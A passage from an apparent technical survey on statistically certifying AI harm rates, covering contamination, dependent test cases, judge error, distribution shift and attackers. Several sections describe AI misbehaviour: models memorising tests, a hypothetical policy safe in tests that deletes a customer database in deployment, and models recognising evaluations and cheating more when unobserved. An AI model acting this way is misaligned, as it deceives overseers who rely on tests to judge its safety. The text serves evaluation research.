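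Their own method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished and its shortlist is frozen. It randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half, uses the scores on one half to set each prompt's weight, and computes the weighted average score on the other. SIREN repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. A resampling procedure then gives confidence intervals, which are valid for large samples.

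The table shows how far three ways of reporting the result were from a common reference, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Subject and search method | Best score on the whole pool | Best prompt from one half, scored on the other (ten splits) | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
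| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Reporting the best score could also reverse the conclusion about whether the tuned system beat the default. For mathematics with random search, the conclusion from the best score matched the reference in only 21 of 44 combinations, compared with 42 for SIREN.

The comparison favours SIREN, however, because the reference uses the same weighting rule. With the setting used in the main experiments, a prompt with 30 per cent accuracy gets only about 5 per cent more weight than one with 25 per cent. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, so a good prompt should score above it even on fresh questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule.

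The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of the winner's curse, since both methods pick a single best prompt and only the second scores it on other questions. This gap is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four rows. It slightly overstates the effect, because choosing a prompt using only half of the pool is less reliable. An error of this size would fit easily within a margin of 0.05, but it would matter to an auditor with a limit of 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the bias also grows with the number of candidates. A developer will deploy one prompt, so a harm certificate should rest on fresh cases scored under that prompt, not on a weighted average of the shortlist.

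### Test cases in the training data

A developer can fit a test without ever seeing a score if the test cases end up in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models with 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

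With ten or fewer copies, the models solved hardly more problems than with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none, regardless of model size or number of copies. The models had memorised the solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

Even a single copy affected a more sensitive measure, the probability that a model assigns to the correct solutions. Almost all models trained with one copy did better on this measure than the estimated limit for uncontaminated models of any size. That estimate relies on extending a fitted curve indefinitely, so it is less certain than the direct comparison with reworded problems. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect, as did choosing words more randomly when generating answers. At high contamination, raising the sampling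 temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40.

These models are thousands of times smaller than current ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one for each combination of size and number of copies. At a given number of copies, larger models benefited more from contamination, but they also lost the advantage sooner when trained longer with fresh text. The threshold of about 100 copies may therefore not apply to a frontier model.

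A memorised test set affects a harm certificate in the same way as a rule that is harmless on exactly the sampled cases. A model might refuse the published wording of a dangerous request but answer a paraphrase. Larger samples from the same published set would not reveal this, but testers can score each case and a newly written version of it. The difference between the two scores lies between −1 and 1, so estimating its average to within 0.05 takes 2,952 pairs. A large difference is a warning sign of memorisation, but a small one does not rule it out, since a model may also recognise close paraphrases. Testers avoid the problem more reliably by writing or collecting the cases after training ends and keeping them private.

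## Test cases that depend on one another

Testers often add cases by rewording old ones, which is the easiest way to make more. Suppose a tester writes 500 templates for dangerous requests and fills in each one with 20 different substances, targets or phrasings, which gives 10,000 cases. If the templates are a fair sample of what users will ask, measured harm is still correct on average. But a model that complies with one variant of a template tends to comply with the others, so measured harm varies more from sample to sample than it would with 10,000 independent cases.

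### Where dependence comes from

Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that real benchmarks come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Other tests include several questions about one document, or one question translated into many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* measured the effect of such grouping on three tests of Anthropic models by dividing a standard error that allows for the groups by one that ignores them. The last column follows from the square of that ratio.

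| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Independent questions with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise result. Testers therefore can't apply a correction factor from one test to another.

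Repeated answers to one prompt are also dependent. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported a harmful response for four prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. Users see individual responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the variance only up to a limit. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

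In logs, the turns of one conversation share a topic and a user, so counting the whole conversation as one case is safer. Conversations from the same user can also depend on one another. A thousand conversations from 50 people may provide little more information than 50 independent cases if each person keeps asking for the same thing.

### What 10,000 cases from 500 templates are worth

Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, credits to Leslie Kish. For groups of m cases it is

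1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the harm scores of two cases in the same group. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The variance of measured harm is then the same as for 10,000/6.7, or about 1,490, independent cases.

To get a distribution-free bound, testers average the 20 scores for each template. The 500 averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the correct expected value, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them with n = 500.

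| What testers count | n | Hoeffding margin (δ = 0.05) | Upper limit if no case shows harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, as if independent | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Effective sample size for ρ = 0.3 | about 1,490 | 0.035 | 0.20% |
| Templates | 500 | 0.061 | 0.60% |

The two lower rows differ because the figure of 1,490 depends on the correlation being 0.3, whereas the figure of 500 holds even if all variants of a template succeed or fail together. Kaur describes putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent cases as a first-order heuristic, and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

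For a certificate, the bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the correlation in advance, and it can differ from rule to rule. If a test finds no harm, every score is 0 and the correlation cannot be estimated. Suppose one template in 300 makes the model comply with every variant, so that the harm rate is 0.33 per cent. A sample of 500 templates will contain no such template 19 per cent of the time, so a tester who reports the limit of 0.20 per cent whenever no harm is found will be wrong far more often than the permitted 5 per cent. Only the count of 500 templates therefore supports a certificate, and it is too small for the running example's margin of 0.05, which takes 738 templates.

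Testers can also apply Maurer and Pontil's bound, which uses the sample variance, to the 500 template averages. This recovers some of the lost precision without assuming a value for the correlation. If measured harm is 3 per cent and the correlation is about 0.3, the margin is 0.034.

Adding variants of the same templates helps only up to a limit. At a correlation of 0.3, 500 templates are equivalent to at most 1,667 independent cases, however many variants each has. For the margin of 0.05, 738 templates with one variant each are enough. A tester with a fixed budget should usually write more templates rather than more variants.

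All this assumes that the templates are themselves a sample from a larger population. According to *GYROval*, whether researchers need to allow for groups depends on how they draw the data, not on correlation alone. Suppose a product only ever sends the model these 500 templates, all equally often, and testers draw 20 variants of each at random. The choice of templates then adds no uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the scores to have the same distribution, so all 10,000 cases count and the margin is 0.014.

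For a finite class, the union bound applies as before, with templates in place of cases, so certifying 1,000 versions of an assistant requires 2,120 templates. For filters of dimension 11 that only answer or refuse, the classical bound requires about 561,000 templates with 20 variants each, compared with 447,000 with one variant each. The number rises because the filters can produce more patterns of answers and refusals on 20 variants than on one, and the proof does not use the extra precision that the additional variants provide.

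Many evaluators use normal approximations that allow for groups, but these need a fair number of groups to be accurate. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent are wrong 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that even intervals adjusted for groups did not achieve their stated confidence level in simulations with up to 100 questions. They prefer Bayesian methods for such small tests.

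NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends mixed models, which estimate how much of the variance lies between questions and how much between repeated answers to the same question. In data from 22 language models, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check, so an auditor who wants a certificate valid for any distribution can't rely on those intervals.

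### Dependence that fades with time

Logged requests can depend on one another even though they have no clear groups. For example, a trick for getting round a filter may spread on a forum, and similar requests then arrive for hours. But if the influence of past requests fades, requests far enough apart are nearly independent. Sergei Bernstein used this idea in the 1920s to split a sequence into separated blocks, and Bin Yu extended it to uniform bounds in 1994.

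The mixing coefficient β(a) measures the dependence that remains after a gap of a cases. Knowing the history so far can change the probabilities of events that involve only cases at least a steps ahead. β(a) is the average, over all possible histories, of the largest such change for each history. It is 0 for independent cases.

Let the distribution of cases stay the same over time, and divide the n cases into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a. Any two odd-numbered blocks have at least a cases between them. Replacing these μ blocks by independent ones with the same distribution changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a). Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the μ block averages. The same holds for the even-numbered blocks, and if overall measured harm is off by more than ε, at least one of the two sets must be too. For one rule, this gives

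P(|measured harm − expected harm| > ε) ≤ 4 exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The sample size is now the number of blocks, μ. For K rules, only the first term is multiplied by K, because the replacement affects only the cases. For an infinite class, the first term becomes a uniform bound for μ independent blocks.

Suppose β(a) = exp(−a/100), so that dependence falls by about two thirds with every 100 requests. In the running example, 922 blocks of 1,213 requests in each set are enough, or about 2.24 million requests in total. For 1,000 rules, the total is about 6 million. Testers need to score only some of these requests. For a single rule, they can score 783 requests spaced 1,127 apart in a log of about 880,000.

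The weak point is β. It covers every event that could distinguish one future from another, so a tester who finds no correlation between successive harm scores has checked only a small part of it. Slow dependence can also be invisible in a log. Suppose users' behaviour switches between two states about once in a million requests, and a rule's harm is 1 per cent in one state and 30 per cent in the other. A log of 100,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of containing no switch. Without a switch, the harm scores look independent, although β(1,213) is close to one half. No analysis of that log can reveal the dependence, so the fading rate has to come from knowledge of how the requests arise.

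Testers can certify the log itself without any such assumption by drawing requests from it at random. They need the assumption about β to extend the result to the process that produced the log.

### Errors that the judge makes on every sample

Dependence between test cases makes an estimate less precise, and sampling more groups or blocks solves this problem. A larger sample does not, however, reduce the error from an automated judge that consistently misses one kind of harm.

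Suppose a judge flags half of all harmful answers and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 12 per cent of answers are harmful, it will flag about 6.9 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88). With 738 cases and a margin of 0.05, the upper bound is typically about 0.119, so the system fails an auditor's limit of 0.10. With 18,445 cases, the margin falls to 0.01 and the bound to about 0.079. The system then passes, although its true rate of harm is above the limit, because the extra cases narrow the margin without correcting the judge's errors.

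Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations, where intervals that ignore the choice of judge and prompt contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. He also had three language models judge 141 answers to safety prompts under many settings. Disagreement about which answers were unsafe made up 43.9 per cent of the variance, while the wording of the prompt contributed under 5 per cent. Intervals that left out these sources of error contained the true value 80 per cent of the time instead of 93. Adding more items averages out disagreement over individual answers, but not a judge's general leniency or strictness.

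The wording of the judge's prompt can matter much more than this. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 different prompts, and the measured rate of harm shifted by up to 24.2 percentage points, almost five times the margin in the running example. The experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

Asking the same judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected ten judgments per item from each of seven models. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judgments of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that juries of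 repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Evaluators need some cases that people have labelled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample.

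One correction uses the judge's two error rates. If t is the share of harmful answers it flags and f the share of harmless ones, then

true harm = (flagged share − f) / (t − f).

For the judge above, this is (0.0688 − 0.01)/0.49 = 0.12, the correct value. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to set a pass mark for certification. A limit of 0.10 on true harm corresponds to a flagged share of 0.059, and the paper lowers the mark further because t and f are estimates. With 10,000 judged answers and 500 labelled ones, of which 100 are harmful, the system passes if the judge flags less than about 4.7 per cent. The paper presents the guarantee as valid for finite samples, but its formula uses a quantile of the normal distribution and estimated variances. With few labelled harms, an auditor should use exact limits on t and f instead.

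Prediction-powered inference, which the Network's guidance also mentions, takes the judge's average score over a large sample and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled cases, without using the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared corrected and uncorrected 90 per cent intervals for how often one model beats another. When the judge's bias was substantial, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones kept their stated coverage.

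If judged cases are unlimited and people label m random cases, the variance in the example is about 0.066/m for prediction-powered inference, 0.106/m for averaging the human labels and ignoring the judge, and 0.161/m for the correction by error rates. In this example, the correction by error rates is therefore worse than using no judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when that correction beats human labels alone. The correction does best when the judge is accurate and about half of the answers are harmful, so it is poorly suited to rare harms. None of the seven judges tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough for it to beat human labels alone. Its advantage is that it stays correct when the labelled set contains a larger share of harmful answers than the test does, as long as t and f are the same in both. They won't be if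 the labelled harms are easier to recognise.

For a distribution-free certificate, estimating the average difference between human and judge scores to within 0.05 takes at least 2,952 human labels, the same number as for pairs of original and reworded cases. These labels are in addition to the judged cases. If people label the test themselves, 738 cases are enough, so using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed at this margin.

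Combining a judge with human labels becomes useful when the margin is small and the judge is rarely wrong. With a margin of 0.01 and a judge that disagrees with people on 2 per cent of cases, Bernstein's inequality requires about 2,000 human labels, compared with about 8,000 for human labels alone if 12 per cent of answers are harmful. Disagreement has to be rare relative to harm for this to work. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a judge gave the same label to 90.3 per cent of 1,050 answers, while only 3.7 per cent of the whole collection of 41,944 was harmful. The labelled answers may have been harder than average, but disagreement at this rate could easily exceed the rate of harm. The two people also agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with one of them, so the human labels are imperfect too.

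Labelled cases can be dependent too, and 1,000 labels on variants of 50 templates count as only 50 in a distribution-free bound. A uniform guarantee must also allow for the judge's error differing from rule to rule. If the rules differ only in which requests they refuse, one set of labelled answers works for all of them. If they write different answers, people have to label answers from every rule, and a developer who picks the rule with the lowest judged harm will tend to pick one whose harm the judge misses. In that case, it takes fewer labels to choose the rule with the judge's help and then have people label 738 fresh cases under that rule alone.

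## Deployment inputs that the test did not represent

A certificate covers only the distribution the test cases came from, even if testers draw the cases independently and people label every answer correctly. Suppose an assistant's expected harm is 0.02 on English requests and 0.20 on requests in other languages. Its expected harm is 0.029 in a test where 5 per cent of requests are in other languages, but 0.092 in deployment if 40 per cent of users' requests are.

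With 738 test cases, the upper limit is typically 0.079, already below the true figure of 0.092. With 18,445 cases, it falls to 0.039, further from the figure the auditor needs, because the larger sample estimates 0.029 more precisely.

Real gaps can be much wider. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses language models that scored 95 per cent in evaluation and 34 per cent in deployment. It attributes the gap to two assumptions about the task and two about outcomes. The task assumptions concern how well the test conversations match real ones, which testers can check by sampling. The outcome assumptions concern what people do after the conversation, which sampling more conversations would not reveal.

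### How much shift a certificate tolerates

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For harm between 0 and 1, moving from one distribution to the other changes a rule's expected harm by at most this distance. This bound is the same for every rule, so a uniform guarantee still holds after any shift if testers add the distance to the margin.

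In the example, the distance is 0.35 and the upper limit becomes 0.43, which is correct but useless. The method works better for small shifts. With an auditor's limit of 0.10 and a certified upper limit of 0.079, the system still passes if the distance is at most 0.021.

Testers can't tell from the test results how large the distance is, because the results contain no information about deployment. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that if the test evidence leaves a deployment claim open, no score or uncertainty estimate calculated from that evidence alone can settle it. To settle the claim, testers need new measurements or structural assumptions.

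### Reweighting a known shift

If testers know how the distributions differ, they can correct for the difference by multiplying the harm on each test case by a weight. The weight is the probability of such a case in deployment divided by its probability in the test. English requests get a weight of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and other requests get 0.40/0.05, or 8. The weighted average then has an expected value of 0.092.

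The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few cases have large weights. Weighted scores range from 0 to 8, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 47,200 cases for one rule. Bernstein's inequality requires only about 3,030 if testers subtract one half from every harm score before weighting and add it back at the end, which they can do because the weights average 1. The variance is then at most a quarter of the average squared weight of 3.58.

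The weights depend on the case, not on the rule, so the same weighted sample can certify many rules. For 1,000 versions of the assistant, the union bound raises the required sample size to about 8,700. The method also works for infinite classes of rules, because multiplying all harm functions by the same weights does not increase their pseudo-dimension.

Reweighting is valid only under two conditions. First, the test must include every kind of request that occurs in deployment. If no test request is in Thai, reweighting can't show how the assistant behaves in Thai. Second, the test requests in each group must resemble the deployment requests in that group. If the Spanish test requests are about cooking but real Spanish speakers mostly ask about medicines, weighting by language gives the wrong answer.

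A developer who can still collect data has simpler options. Drawing test requests in the same proportions as in deployment brings the number of cases needed for one rule back to 738. If nobody knows those proportions, testers can certify each of the two language groups separately, with 877 cases per group. These 1,754 cases cover every possible mix, because a weighted average of two estimates that are each within 0.05 is also within 0.05. The second condition still applies.

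### One model in many environments

A developer may need to certify a model for many customers whose requests differ. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed model and m known environments, each with its own distribution of cases. Testers want to estimate expected harm in all m environments to within ε, with overall failure probability δ. They can choose test cases freely and use earlier results to decide what to test next.

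The simplest method tests each environment separately. For 20 environments, the union bound requires 1,337 cases in each, or 26,740 in total.

Wu and colleagues prove that for some sets of environments no method does much better: every method needs at least on the order of m/ε² cases. In their construction, each environment consists of a single request that occurs in no other environment. The model answers at random, and its probability of doing harm on each request is either slightly above or slightly below one half. Determining which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers to that request, and answers to other requests give no information about it. Estimating only the harm in the worst environment is no easier, since any environment could be the worst.

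Covering more environments takes many more test cases than covering more rules, because testers can score all the rules on the same cases. If environments have nothing in common, each needs its own cases.

Most real environments do overlap, and testers can then draw all cases from one shared distribution q and reweight them for each environment. The loss of precision in an environment with distribution p depends on

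χ²(p‖q) = average of (p/q − 1)² over cases drawn from q,

which equals the average squared weight minus 1. For a given q, some environment has the largest χ². Wu and colleagues define V as the smallest value to which a good choice of q can reduce this maximum. If all environments are identical, V is 0. If they have no cases in common, V is m − 1. Their protocol needs a number of cases of order

(1 + V) ln(m/δ) / ε².

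The proof divides the sample into blocks. For each environment, testers compute the weighted average over each block and take the median of these averages, which prevents a few cases with huge weights from ruining the estimate. Each block average has the correct expected value, and the variance of one weighted score is at most 1 + V. If a block has 8(1 + V)/ε² cases, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that its average is off by more than ε to one in eight. The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half of the block averages are, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. A number of blocks proportional to ln(m/δ) is therefore enough for a union bound over the environments.

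For example, suppose a developer has 20 business customers. For each customer, 90 per cent of requests come from a common pool, and 10 per cent are of a kind that only that customer sends. The best shared test draws about 67 per cent of its cases from the common pool and 1.7 per cent from each customer's own kind. When testers estimate harm for one customer, they give common requests a weight of 1.35, that customer's own kind 6.0, and other customers' kinds 0. The average squared weight is 1.81, so V is 0.81.

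Because the largest weight is small, testers can use the plain weighted average with Bernstein's inequality instead of medians. The table gives the number of cases for this number of customers and for larger numbers with the same pattern of requests.

| Customers (m) | V | One shared test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | about 3,000 | 26,740 |
| 100 | 2.6 | about 8,100 | 165,900 |
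| 1,000 | 15.5 | about 53,100 | 2.12 million |

To certify 1,000 versions of the assistant for all 20 customers, testers need the bound to hold for 20,000 combinations, which takes about 6,000 shared cases.

The logarithm of m is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues construct m environments from a number of request types proportional to ln m. Each environment contains half of the types in equal shares. Although V is at most 1 in this construction, every protocol needs on the order of ln(m)/ε² cases.

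They prove that the dependence on V is also unavoidable, though only for protocols whose weights are not too extreme. When the weights are more extreme, V can overstate the difficulty. Suppose a region has probability 0.005 in one environment, but the shared test reaches it only about once in 8 million cases. The weights there are about 40,000, and χ² is about 200. But the region can add at most 0.005 to expected harm, so testers can leave it out and add 0.005 to the margin.

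The same reasoning extends the method to infinite families of environments. Testers choose a finite list so that every environment is within total variation distance ε/2 of one on the list, then certify the listed environments to within ε/2. Suppose a case is a conversation of k messages, each independently hostile with probability θ, and environments differ only in θ. Wu and colleagues show that on the order of √k ln(k/(εδ))/ε² cases are enough to cover every θ from 0 to 1, however harm depends on the pattern of hostile messages.

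All of this requires testers to know the environments' distributions, because the weights depend on them. The guarantee does not cover a new customer whose requests resemble nobody else's.

### Claims about every input

Wu and colleagues show that black-box tests, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, generally cannot establish that a model never fails. They consider models whose inputs are n binary digits. Suppose testers may try T inputs and want to know, to within M, how many of the 2^n possible inputs make the model fail. If T(2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^n, no testing strategy can do this with a probability of two thirds for every model in a class that includes quite small circuits.

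In the proof, a coin toss selects one of two models. One never fails, while the other fails on a random block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The testers try an input in this block with probability at most 1/4. If they miss it, both models give the same answers on every tested input, and no estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. The testers are therefore wrong with probability at least 3/8. The failing model can be fairly simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

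A model that adds two whole numbers below 1,048,576 has about 1.1 trillion possible input pairs. With a billion tests, a tester cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that gets 273 pairs wrong.

An average-harm certificate is unaffected. A model with 273 wrong pairs fails on about one pair in 4 billion, so its expected harm under uniformly random pairs is negligible. But testing cannot support the claim that the model is always right.

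The result also depends on how freely models in the class can vary. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so five random inputs have a 97 per cent chance of revealing an error. Nobody has shown that a language model's errors must be spread out in this way.

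### Contexts that the test rarely or never reaches

If a context makes up one case in 10,000 of the test distribution, a sample of 738 cases has about a 93 per cent chance of missing it. This hardly matters if the context is equally rare in deployment, because it can then add at most 0.0001 to expected harm. The omission is dangerous if the context is common in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

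Srivastava compares a safe model with one that differs from it only in the rare context. Let a be the context's frequency in the test and b its frequency in deployment, and let L be the difference in expected harm between the two models within the context. For any way of estimating deployment harm from n random test cases, the average error for at least one of the models is at least

(bL/4)(1 − a)ⁿ.

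The last factor is the probability that the context never occurs in the test, in which case the two models produce identical test results. Suppose snow occurs on one test trip in 10,000 and on half of the owner's trips, and the unsafe model always does full harm in snow. With 738 test trips, the average error is at least 0.116, more than twice the running example's margin.

About 30,000 random trips give a 95 per cent chance of at least one in snow, but estimating harm in snow to within 0.05 takes 738 snowy trips, which would require about 7.4 million random ones. Testers who know that snow matters should instead make 738 trips in snow deliberately.

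Choosing test cases deliberately helps only if testers know which inputs are likely to be harmful. Srivastava also analyses a model whose harmful inputs are scattered so that every query has the same small probability a of hitting one, however testers choose it. The lower bound on the error is then (aL/4)(1 − na). In this construction the harmful inputs are on average no more common in deployment than in the test, so if a is one in 10,000, the bound is about 0.00002. A bound this small is irrelevant to a margin of 0.05 but could matter for catastrophic harms.

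A test may be unable to produce some of the situations an agent could encounter in deployment. Suppose the file assistant's test environment contains no live customer database. A policy could behave perfectly in every situation the test can produce, then delete the database as soon as it finds one. In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, Liu describes this as an unsafe policy that copies a safe one on every history the evaluator can reach. Both policies produce the same distribution of test results, so no number of runs can distinguish them. If each run instead has a small probability *a* of reaching the dangerous situations, detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/*a* runs.

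This problem arises even for a single policy fixed in advance, so a simple rule class doesn't solve it. According to Liu, test results can certify a deployment only with "bridge assumptions" that connect test situations to deployment situations. Testers could extend the test to the missing situations, for instance by adding a copy of the database. They could restrict what policies can do outside the test, perhaps with a permission system that blocks deletions regardless of the model's output. Or they could use trusted evidence other than behaviour, such as an inspection of the code that enforces the permissions. Without a bridge, testers can still use the tests to find bugs and estimate risk on the distribution they cover.

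An auditor can also limit how much harm the missing situations add. If they make up at most 1 per cent of deployment, and the other cases follow the test distribution, they raise expected harm by at most 0.01. The developer could monitor how often unfamiliar situations occur, or have the agent stop in them and ask a person. Both measures rely on a detector, which may fail to recognise situations that nobody tested.

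A limited release avoids the difficulty if the first users resemble later ones, because testers can then draw the 738 cases from real use. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The new tests cover situations that have already caused trouble, but they don't give a rate of harm for situations that haven't.

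### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, for example because a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers. If such a cue changes a model's behavior, the cue is part of the case, just like snow. Most deployment cases lack it. If all test cases contain the cue, neither a larger sample from the same test nor reweighting can show how the model behaves without it.

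Models can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

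The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. These are correlations, and Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. A certificate from this test would have overstated harm for these six models. But a gap of up to 37 points is far outside a margin of 0.05, and the test results alone don't show its direction.

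Other results point the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the task measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same statement reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. An auditor who tested Fable 5.2 only with the statement, using enough runs for a margin of 5 percentage points, would certify a limit of 12 per cent, about a third of the rate without the statement. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

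Experiments on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior have also had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing statements about being in a test had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. In another, such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a third, training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models never mentioned a test.

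Counting such mentions can therefore miss part of the problem, but system cards usually rely on this method, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude.

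For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also checked whether the internal signs were connected to something the model did. In 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, and objects that the system card does not report the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. If the same share applied to a harm test and the judge was right, the test could misstate expected harm by up to 0.43. The actual error is probably smaller, since not every choice affects harm, but a certificate has to allow for the full 0.43 unless the effect has been measured.

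Test recognition seems to be increasing across developers. The system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by the firm Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Developers have responded mainly by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having models continue real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. For agents, a second language model simulates the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic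 now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but Anthropic's Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Both companies therefore also rely on other evidence. For the 5.2 models, which said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, Anthropic used monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of this evidence could serve as a bridge, in Liu's terms, but neither company has turned it into a number that an auditor could add to a margin.

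Testers can measure the effect of a cue by running the same cases with and without it. As with original and reworded requests, 2,952 pairs are enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.05. This method works only for cues that testers know how to remove.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than certificates when deployment inputs differ from those in the test. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in production. Such a test can help a developer choose between two models even if it misestimates the harm of both.

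### Users who search for failures

Some users try many requests until one gets past the safeguards. Their requests may not follow the distribution of ordinary traffic, but if they draw them from it at random, a certificate still limits their chance of success. With k attempts, that chance is at most k times the harm rate. After 738 test cases without harm, the rate is below 0.41 per cent, so a user with 100 independent attempts could have up to a 34 per cent chance of success. Keeping the chance below 10 per cent for 1,000 attempts requires a harm rate of about one in 10,000, and so about 30,000 test cases without harm.

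More generally, if no kind of request is more than k times as common among attackers as in the test, expected harm under attack is at most k times expected harm in the test. This bound holds for all rules at once. But skilled attackers can write a request that would never occur in ordinary traffic, in which case no finite k applies.

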